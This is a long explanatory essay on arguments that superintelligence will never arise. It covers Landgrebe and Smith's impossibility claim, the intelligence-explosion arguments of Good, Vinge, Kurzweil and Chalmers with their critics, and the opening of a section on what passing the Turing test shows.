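# Arguments that superintelligence will never arise: the limits of the Turing test and the case against the singularity

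## What is being denied, and in what sense it is called impossible

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such machine exists, and mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the early days of computing over whether one ever could. The sceptics deny different things. Some hold that no computer will ever match the general intelligence of an ordinary person, let alone surpass it. Others expect machines to overtake people, but doubt one well-known account of how, in which machines improve themselves faster and faster until they far surpass us.

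### The terms of the dispute

The nearer goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, about as well as they do. Researchers set different standards for it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and checks for them with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems of 2024 and 2025 fell short of that standard because they did very well on knowledge but badly on long-term memory, and the definition requires parity across the whole range of abilities. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the well-educated adult as a yardstick, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful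 way.

The sceptics who go furthest are Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they count an AI as AGI if it is at least as intelligent as people, or if it copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. They think engineers will never build an AI even as intelligent as a crow.

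Recursive self-improvement means AI systems making better AI systems, which then do the same. If the process accelerates until machines far surpass people, it becomes an intelligence explosion, a phrase that the British mathematician I. J. Good introduced in 1965. The singularity is the break in human history that such an explosion would supposedly cause. That word goes back to a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann, which his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) found that the careful accounts all include superintelligence, acceleration, and a discontinuity beyond which nobody can foresee events. They disagree about how long the change would take, with estimates ranging from hours to decades.

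People also use "singularity" loosely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that we are now "in the singularity". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reports that some experts disagree because AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter.

### What a computer is, and how a model learns

Anyone who argues that computers cannot do something needs a definition of a computer, and the usual one is Alan Turing's. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary device with an endless tape of squares, each blank or carrying one symbol. A head sits over one square at a time. The device is always in one of a finite number of states, and a table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, based on its current state and the symbol under the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an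 example with two states. In the first state, the machine writes 0, moves right and switches to the second. In the second, it writes 1, moves right and switches back. Starting on a blank tape, it prints 010101 and continues the pattern forever.

Machines with longer tables can add, sort or play chess. Turing also designed a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine off its own tape and imitates it, much as one laptop can run any program. A task is computable if some Turing machine can carry it out, given enough time and memory. Most computer scientists accept that Turing machines can work out anything a step-by-step procedure could. This includes AI because, as Landgrebe and Smith note, even a program that has learned from data is a set of Turing-computable models once it is running.

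A problem is intractable if it is computable in principle but every method of solving it takes time that grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. Suppose a machine must find the one correct setting of a row of on-off switches and has no better method than trying every setting. Each extra switch doubles the work. With 100 switches, a machine that tries a billion settings a second needs about 40 trillion years to get through them all.

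Nobody writes out the rules of a modern AI model by hand. Engineers start from a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers in it, and a stock of examples. Each example pairs an input x with a correct output y. For a language model the input is a stretch of text, and the correct output is the word (or piece of a word) that comes next. The model f makes its guess, f(x), and a loss function ℓ scores how far the guess is from y. Training consists of nudging the adjustable numbers, over and over, so as to lower the average loss across all n examples:

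average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Developers then usually train the model further by trial and error, rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. They ultimately want the model to do well on cases it wasn't trained on. A low average loss is a good guide to that as long as the new cases resemble the training cases. A difference between the two is called distribution shift, and much of the scepticism about AGI depends on it.

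Models trained this way differ greatly from the chatbots of 2023. As of December 2026, the leading models work as agents that take a goal, operate a computer, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved famous mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. They write most of the code at the leading companies that build them, though people still set the direction and the models' abilities remain uneven. The open question in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* is whether this kind of self-improvement can ever snowball.

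### Three denials that come apart

Somebody who doubts the singularity may be denying that machines will ever reach AGI, that they will ever improve themselves at an accelerating rate, or that they will ever far exceed people. These denials are easy to confuse, but the arguments for them are quite different.

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, denies only the acceleration. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but gave several reasons for thinking a runaway improbable. Without one, he wrote, we might still get superhuman machines but have to program much of them "painfully ourselves". Yampolskiy (2017), a computer scientist who leans towards expecting a singularity, reads him the same way in a reply, *The Singularity May Be Near*. Walsh leaves open how far these machines would surpass people.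 He grants that the physical limits on electronics probably lie well beyond those on brains, but sees little reason why the limits of intelligence must lie far beyond our own.

Whether a runaway is impossible also depends on how fast growth must be to count as one. For Walsh, exponential growth is enough, in which intelligence doubles in every fixed period, as 2ᵗ does each time t rises by one. Other writers mean hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, as 1/(1 − t) does when t reaches 1. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also describes growth between the two, which is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. Showing that intelligence cannot become infinite by a finite date therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

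Landgrebe and Smith deny that AGI is possible because they think the human brain and nervous system are too complex for any mathematical model that a computer could run. From this they infer that there can be no singularity. A singularity, they argue, would need an AI able to engineer a machine more intelligent than itself. In the early stages such an AI would need human help, so it would have to persuade people to bring about a series of highly complex goals, and they think only an AGI could do this.

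The steps follow, but the claim that only an AGI could set off accelerating self-improvement is doubtful. AI companies already want better AI and hardly need persuading. One can also imagine a program that is brilliant at designing learning algorithms but too poor at conversation to be an AGI, with human colleagues supplying whatever it lacks. If it helped to build a better successor, and the successor did the same in less time, self-improvement would be accelerating, at least for a while. So a proof that AGI is impossible would leave the question of acceleration partly open. It would come much closer to settling the question of superintelligence, since a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything would already have roughly matched ordinary people.

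Superintelligence could also arrive without an explosion. Machines might improve by modest steps for a century, mostly through human effort, and end up far ahead of us. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose view Eden reports, accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the idea of a break, because on a cosmic scale he sees one more step in a long series. Self-improvement might also accelerate for a few years and then stop at a ceiling not far above human level. Even good arguments against an explosion mostly show only that superintelligence would take longer, so anyone who claims it will never arise by any route has to show either that AGI is out of reach or that intelligence has a ceiling close to ours.

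### Four kinds of "cannot"

Walsh calls a singularity improbable, while Landgrebe and Smith call it impossible. The second edition of their book (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) describe their claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI as "modal and universal". What would establish such a claim depends on the kind of impossibility they mean.

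Some things are impossible because they contradict logic or mathematics. The standard example in computing is a program that solves the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. One could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it loops for ever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. Turing's 1936 proof dealt with a closely related question, whether a machine will go on printing digits without end.

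This result applies to every computer anyone will ever build. Walsh points out that better performance does not make such problems decidable, so a superintelligence could not decide them either. But the proof rules out only a method that works in all cases, and we can still tell that many particular programs stop. The limit also does not make machines less capable than people unless people can exceed it.

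Other things contradict the laws of physics. A perpetual-motion machine, which would do work for ever without a source of energy, is mathematically consistent but violates conservation of energy. Claims of this kind need careful wording. Landgrebe and Smith's own example is the "scallop theorem" about swimming in very thick fluids, which they state as though no swimmer could move forward in them. The theorem applies only to a simple opening and closing stroke that looks the same in reverse. Bacteria, for which water is effectively that thick, swim by rotating their tails.

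A task may also break no law and still need more resources than anyone could practically have, as with the row of 100 switches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions computable functions that may need more memory than could be built from all the atoms in the universe. Such a barrier is about as firm as a physical one, but only for the task exactly as stated. An approximate answer, or an answer for the cases that come up in practice, may need far fewer resources.

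The last kind of impossibility covers things that are beyond present methods. In 2022 Landgrebe and Smith gave controlled nuclear fusion with a positive energy output as an example. That December the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a capsule of hydrogen fuel and got 3.15 megajoules back, as the American Institute of Physics reported in *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal*. The example still partly holds, because the lasers drew far more energy than that from the grid and fusion power stations remain a distant prospect. But it shows how quickly claims of this kind can start to weaken.

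Landgrebe and Smith say that they mean "impossible" primarily in the mathematical sense, as when the halting problem is called unsolvable, so their case does not rest on the limits of present technology. They also compare AGI to perpetual motion. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, thinks they have not justified either comparison. The halting problem was proved unsolvable by contradiction, and Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, finds no proof of that kind in their book. He finds a survey of known mathematical methods, all of which fall short of modelling a brain, followed by the conclusion that no method could do it. The argument is missing the premise that no other methods remain to be discovered.

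Landgrebe and Smith anticipated this objection. They reply that new methods would require a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled this out. "We are not holding our breath," Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022). Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. Rapaport's argument is stronger. The opinion of eminent physicists is some evidence that a discovery is unlikely, but "never" also covers methods nobody has thought of yet, so defending it requires a reason that does not depend on which methods are already known.

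In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith shift the claim somewhat. They now argue that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions needed to model a complex system such as the brain, but they do not consider its workings uncomputable once known. This is a weaker kind of impossibility than the one in the halting problem. It could still support "never" if they can show that no amount of measurement or mathematical invention would supply an adequate model, and that no machine could reach AGI without one.

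## The case for an intelligence explosion: Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Chalmers

Most arguments that superintelligence will never arise are responses to an older argument that it will arrive rapidly. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, stated that older argument in one short paragraph. Vernor Vinge added a predicted date, Ray Kurzweil added trend curves, and the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as premises that a critic can accept or reject one at a time.

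### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess how later ones would work, because machines would be designing them. By an ultraintelligent machine Good meant one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which makes it a superintelligence. His argument, with the missing step put in, runs as follows:

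1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine. (Good thought this more likely than not before the year 2000.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is far better at it than any person.
3. It can therefore design a better machine than people can. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The same holds for its successor, and for every machine after that.
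5. *Hidden premise:* each improvement makes the next one at least as easy.
6. So there will be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good assumes in his first premise that a superintelligence exists, then argues about what would follow, so he can't refute somebody who thinks people will never build one. Later versions of the argument avoid this problem by starting from a machine only slightly more intelligent than its makers.

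The fifth premise is missing from Good's paragraph, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. In an example Gwern quotes, the technology writer Ramez Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. He calculates that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

That is too harsh, because it gives a team of intelligence 1 only enough skill to build a mind of intelligence 1, and in the example the team has just built a 2. If we set the scale so that a 1 can build a 2, then the 2 can build a 2.83, which can build a 3.36, which can build a 3.67. Every machine designs a better one, as Good's third and fourth steps require, but the series never gets past 4. A machine nearly four times as intelligent as a team of engineers might still deserve the name superintelligence,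 even though there would have been no explosion.

### Vinge's four routes and his wall across the future

Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave four ways that something more intelligent than people might appear. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain. Only the first route requires AGI, so a proof that AGI is impossible would not rule out the other three, although an improved human brain would not be a machine.

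The first three routes depend on better hardware, which had been improving at a steady rate for decades. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because of this trend. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for the previous thirty years, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

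Vinge argues by analogy with evolution that prediction fails beyond that point. Animals adapt, but mostly no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that machines running such mental trials at much higher speeds would make the world as different from our past as we are from the animals. Forecasts rely on experience of a world in which people do the inventing, so they would lose their basis. He first noticed the effect among science fiction writers, who felt "an opaque wall across the future".

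A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* answered that we could be like ants to such minds and still predict some of what they do. This seems right, since a weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. But the contributor's point barely weakens the explosion argument, because Vinge infers unpredictability from the explosion and none of Good's steps depends on it.

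Vinge also distinguished a mind that is merely fast, which he called weakly superhuman, from one that is better in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. That doubt counts against his own predicted window, because a hardware trend is grounds for expecting faster minds but doesn't show where a better kind of mind would come from.

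Vinge did describe what we might see if the singularity never came. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could mean that the computers of the day were ten billion times too weak. In that case, Vinge wrote, we would have very powerful computers that never woke up, and hardware performance might level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

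### Kurzweil's law and his two dates

The curves did not level off, at least by Kurzweil's measurements. Kurzweil is an inventor, best known for machines that read print aloud, who later joined Google. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats the growth of computing as one case of the acceleration found in all evolutionary processes, among which he counts both biological evolution and technology. He argues that such a process speeds up because it uses the products of each stage to create the next. As it becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and it speeds up again.

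Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers, starting with the machines used for the 1890 US census, that shows how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's line bent upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

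He also offers a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power available:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

Something that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. If spending on computers rises exponentially, the growth rate itself also rises exponentially, and the result is a double exponential. Even a double exponential stays finite at every date, as Kurzweil acknowledges. The break in history that he predicts would appear only to people who can't keep up.

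Good's hidden premise is in the first equation, which assumes that each addition to knowledge increases power as much as the last, however much people already know. Kurzweil calls this conservative, because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. But if power grew only with the square root of knowledge, and spending stayed constant, the same model would have computing power rising in a straight line. A century of data rules that out for computers, but it can't show whether intelligence responds to effort in the same way.

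The two famous dates are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how Kurzweil's 2005 book reaches the second:

- By the early 2030s, a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
- The world will be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines will perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
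- All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶.
- By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ by itself, and each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil puts the singularity at the last of these steps. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, sees no reason why the threshold should be a billionfold advantage, or why nothing so disruptive should happen in the early 2030s, when machines match humans. Kurzweil's calculation is about hardware, though he agrees that software matters even more. He expects the software to come from copying the design of the brain, but he never estimates how many years that would take or whether it would be finished in time.

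Kurzweil keeps both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In his summary of the book, *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he writes that AI will reach human level by 2029 and then immediately go far beyond it. He predicts that in the late 2030s tiny robots in the blood will connect our brains to extra artificial neurons in the cloud, and that by 2045 this will have expanded our intelligence a millionfold. Kurzweil's singularity is therefore mostly a merger of humans and AI, closer to Vinge's third route than to Good's machines designing machines.

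The newer figures are less dramatic than the 2001 curve. According to the summary, computing per dollar has risen 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939, to half a trillion calculations per second. On average, it doubled every year and a half over 85 years. In an interview with the radio programme Science Friday, Kurzweil called the trend "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". A straight line on such a graph represents ordinary exponential growth, without the upward bend in the 2001 curve that was supposed to show the growth rate itself increasing.

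In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil also forecast that a thousand dollars would buy the computing power of a human brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, around 2023. That is 20 trillion calculations per second per dollar, about forty times the figure he reports for 2024. Inflation explains some of the gap, and the two figures may count different kinds of calculation. At the later rate of doubling, a factor of forty amounts to a delay of about eight years.

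An error of that size is small for this subject. According to Kurzweil, when Stanford University convened experts to discuss his 1999 prediction of human-level AI by 2029, four out of five thought it would take at least a century. Very few would say so now. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) compares superhuman AI with fusion power, which is always said to be 20 years away. That may be fair to the field as a whole, but Kurzweil has not changed his dates.

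### The complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the software half of Kurzweil's forecast. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, we must understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Science would have to accelerate massively to reach a detailed understanding by 2045, and they saw no sign of that happening.

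They expected the opposite because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage that Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*, they observed that the more deeply we study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge we need to describe it, and the more complicated our theories become. A computer has billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution, they wrote, has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. *Existential risk from AI* quotes them as saying that a singularity "might one day occur"; they denied only that it was near.

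In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying. He also argued that the brain's design can't be as intricate as Allen and Greaves suggested, because it has to fit into the genome, which is about 50 million bytes after compression. According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil argued in the book that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, with working models following close behind.

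Allen and Greaves had the stronger argument about neuroscience. Doubling the data about the brain does not double our understanding of it, and a compact genome may still build something very hard to understand, much as a few lines of code can. But AI has since progressed mostly by the last approach on their list, creating something from scratch. Engineers trained today's models without a detailed theory of the brain, so the brake did not slow them. It might still slow AI research itself if improving a learning algorithm also requires ever more specialised knowledge.

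### S-curves, and a doomsday that fell last month

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, objected to the curves themselves. He argued in his contribution to Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* that natural growth that looks exponential usually turns out to be the beginning of an S-curve. For example, rabbits in a new habitat multiply exponentially until food runs short, and then their numbers level off.

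In the standard S-curve, growth is proportional both to the present size N and to the room left below a ceiling K:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is practically exponential. It falls short of a true exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At one per cent of the ceiling the shortfall is one per cent, which nobody could detect in a chart of 49 computers. A fit to the early part of the curve therefore gives almost no information about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. For the same reason, a sceptic can't use the data to show that a ceiling is near.

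Kurzweil anticipated the objection. He agrees that each particular technology follows an S-curve, and in 2001 he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019. But when one technology flattens, he argues, another takes over, as vacuum tubes replaced relays and transistors replaced tubes. He counts at least four such replacements in computing, and thinks the physical limits of computation are more than a century away. These replacements are decent evidence that another will follow, but they don't establish a law, because each depended on somebody finding a new technology in time.

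The most instructive failure of a growth curve concerns people. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* that fitted a formula to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

As the year t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero, so the predicted population becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. The mechanism was plausible too, and resembles Good's. More people produce more inventions, which make it possible to feed still more people.

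| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 |
| November 2022 | 45 | 8 |

The formula's predictions held up well for nearly forty years after publication, and for much of that time the real population was slightly ahead of them. In 1987 the totals still seemed consistent with the predicted doomsday. But the annual growth rate had peaked in 1964 and was already falling, because people who could afford more children were choosing to have fewer. Inventions kept accumulating but no longer led to extra population.

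This is a reason to be wary of Kurzweil's curves, which are also fitted to long stretches of data, although they are milder than von Foerster's and never become infinite. Good's argument is less vulnerable because he extrapolates no curve. But it relies on a feedback loop, and a feedback loop is only as reliable as its least reliable step. The loop behind von Foerster's curve had run for two thousand years and broke within a single generation. Anyone who believes in an intelligence explosion therefore has to give reasons to think that each step in its feedback loop will keep working.

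### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tries to give those reasons. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, which is roughly AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse, and he equates it with superintelligence. The argument has three premises:

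- *Equivalence:* there will be AI, within centuries.
- *Extension:* if there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
- *Amplification:* if there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each comes with the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to hold back. The term does not cover everything that might prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion empty.

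In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by appeal to brain emulation, which means simulating the brain closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

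Chalmers has since given the second argument less weight. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answered 26 commentaries on his paper, including one by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. They pointed out that evolution may almost never produce intelligence. However rare the planets where it does, we would find ourselves on one of them, so our existence is weaker evidence than it seems about how hard it is to produce intelligence.

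Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour, which sets aside the question of whether a machine really understands anything. He also allows an AI to be any artificial system, including one that exploits physical processes no computer could imitate. This answers critics who think the brain does more than compute, but it weakens his conclusion. A sceptic such as Landgrebe or Smith, whose argument is about computers, can accept that *some* artificial system could match us.

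The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same weakness, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning does look extendible, since engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer, as developers of today's leading models have done for years. So if AGI comes from machine learning, the premise looks fairly safe, unless the method stops yielding gains at human level, a possibility Chalmers admits but finds implausible.

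### The proportionality thesis

Amplification restates Good's argument and makes its hidden premise explicit. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₂ the machine it creates, and so on, and let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to its creator's. If every machine in the series can create one at least δ times as intelligent as itself, the series will eventually reach any level we name. If δ is 1.1, a gain of 10 per cent per generation, it takes 49 generations for intelligence to increase a hundredfold.

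Chalmers's argument for continued gains depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever machines become more intelligent, their skill at designing other intelligent machines grows in the same proportion. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and names three ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, so that a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. With gains shrinking at that rate, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

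He adds that the thesis only has to hold for one type of machine, over the 49 generations or so that the argument needs. It could also be about programming ability instead of general intelligence, provided that better programmers can write still better ones. The other abilities we care about would have to rise too, because an explosion confined to programming would be less interesting.

The thesis leaves open how long a generation takes. To address this, Chalmers uses an argument about computer speed that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made in 1985. If human-level machines need two years to double the speed of computers, the faster machines will need one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence will both pass every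 finite level within those four years. This is physically impossible, as Chalmers says, but he thinks both could still go far beyond human levels before reaching a physical limit.

Chalmers offers little support for the thesis itself. He suggests that a 10 per cent gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's ability by more than 10 per cent. He also suggests that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person was enough to make the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. But Turing's career can't show how the difficulty of the next step changes as machines improve. Chalmers falls back on the claim that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a huge gain in speed would have some of the same effects. In his 2012 reply, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what took the Manhattan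 Project five years.

Chalmers reports a schoolteacher's question that exposes a gap in Good's argument. If a superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher, and teaching teachers is part of teaching, then a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'". Nobody believes this. Chalmers suspects that a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the human brain would eventually limit the gains. He thinks designing AI may differ from teaching in these respects. It may well, since engineers can enlarge a computer but not a pupil's brain. However, the form of Good's argument doesn't show that it does.

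The critics of 2012 mostly missed this. Chalmers counted seven wholehearted sceptics among his commentators, of whom only three engaged with his premises in detail. Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful mathematical class. Chalmers replied that it doesn't need to, because mice and Einstein may both belong to the same class as ordinary computers, and there may be plenty of room in that class above Einstein. Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definition requires each gain to be at least δ. That is correct, but McDermott's worry then becomes whether such successors are possible, which Chalmers concedes depends on proportionality. Chalmers wrote that it was "a mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on proportionality.

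Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a defeater, particularly a lack of motivation. People might decide against building AI+, or the machines might see no benefit in creating their own replacements. Vinge had already argued that such restraint could not last, because every advance in automation brings so great an economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else achieves it first. Even if superintelligence never arose for lack of motivation, that would not support the claim that it is impossible.

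### Where each objection strikes

Chalmers asked his opponents to say which step they reject. Most of the main objections challenge the equivalence premise, and so the claim that AGI will arise. Only the last two in the table below would allow for AGI but rule out an intelligence explosion.

| Objection | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| Passing the Turing test does not show intelligence | The decision to measure intelligence by behaviour alone |
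| Computation cannot yield understanding without a body | Equivalence: that an emulated brain would be an AI |
| Gödel's theorem sets minds above machines | Equivalence: that the brain is a machine a computer could match |
| The brain is too complex to model | Equivalence: that we will be able to emulate it |
| Learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable | Equivalence by way of machine learning, and with it the best example of an extendible method |
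| High test scores do not show general ability | The assumption that gains in measured abilities carry over to the rest |
| Programs cannot keep making better programs | Amplification: that every machine in the series can create a better one |
| Improvement gets harder faster than machines get better | The proportionality thesis, and Good's hidden premise |

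## What passing the Turing test shows

Chalmers counts a machine as intelligent if it behaves intelligently. Turing proposed a test for intelligent behaviour in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), and for decades no machine came close to passing it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported that a language model had passed. People who chatted by text with the model and with another person picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. If passing the test shows intelligence, the claim that machines can never be intelligent is already false.

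### The game and its pass mark

Turing started from a party game in which an interrogator has to work out which of two hidden players is a man and which is a woman. The players communicate by typed messages so that their voices don't give them away. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He proposed this question to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

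The man's success rate is therefore the standard. If men fool the interrogator in 40 per cent of their games, a machine has to do so about as often. Turing was less clear about whom the machine should impersonate. It replaces a man who is pretending to be a woman, so perhaps it should also pretend to be a woman. But later in the paper a man takes the woman's part, and most researchers have settled on a version in which a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

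Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He was forecasting how good programs would be by about 2000, but people often read the prediction as a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30 per cent of interrogators. In 2014 a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy named Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of them in five minutes, and the press reported that it had passed, according to The Conversation's *Is passing a Turing Test a true measure of artificial intelligence?* Most experimenters now require a machine to fool 50 per cent of interrogators, the score it would get if they were guessing.

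Turing said in 1952 that the machine should fool a considerable proportion of a jury with no expertise in machines, as Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?*. But he expected interrogators to ask hard questions. In the sample dialogue in his 1950 paper, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, an addition and a chess move. The witness declines to write the sonnet, pauses for about half a minute before answering the sum, and gets it wrong by a hundred.

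### From a good conversation to intelligence

The argument that a pass shows intelligence goes roughly like this:

1. We decide whether other people are intelligent from what they say and do, because we have no access to their thoughts.
2. A typed conversation can turn to almost any subject, so it is a fair sample of what an intelligent being can do.
3. A machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell its side of the conversation from a person's.
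4. So we have no grounds for calling the person intelligent and the machine unintelligent.

The Turing test is appealing because it doesn't require a definition of intelligence. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) defends the test on that ground, pointing out that little was known about human intelligence in 1950, as Turing recognised, and that there is still no widely accepted definition. Nobody checks how a colleague's neurons are firing before deciding that she is clever, and Rapaport sees no reason to hold a machine to a different standard.

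But we know more about the colleague than what she says. She has a brain like ours and grew up much as we did, and people's abilities tend to come together. Somebody who can explain a chess opening can almost certainly also learn a new card game and remember next week that she has learned it. We can't assume this about a machine, whose abilities may come in an unfamiliar combination, so ten minutes of good conversation is weaker evidence about a machine than about a human stranger. Questioning the machine for longer and about more things would fix this, and is consistent with the argument.

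The argument also applies only to machines that pass the test. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, so a machine could fail his game and still think.

### Machines that might pass without intelligence

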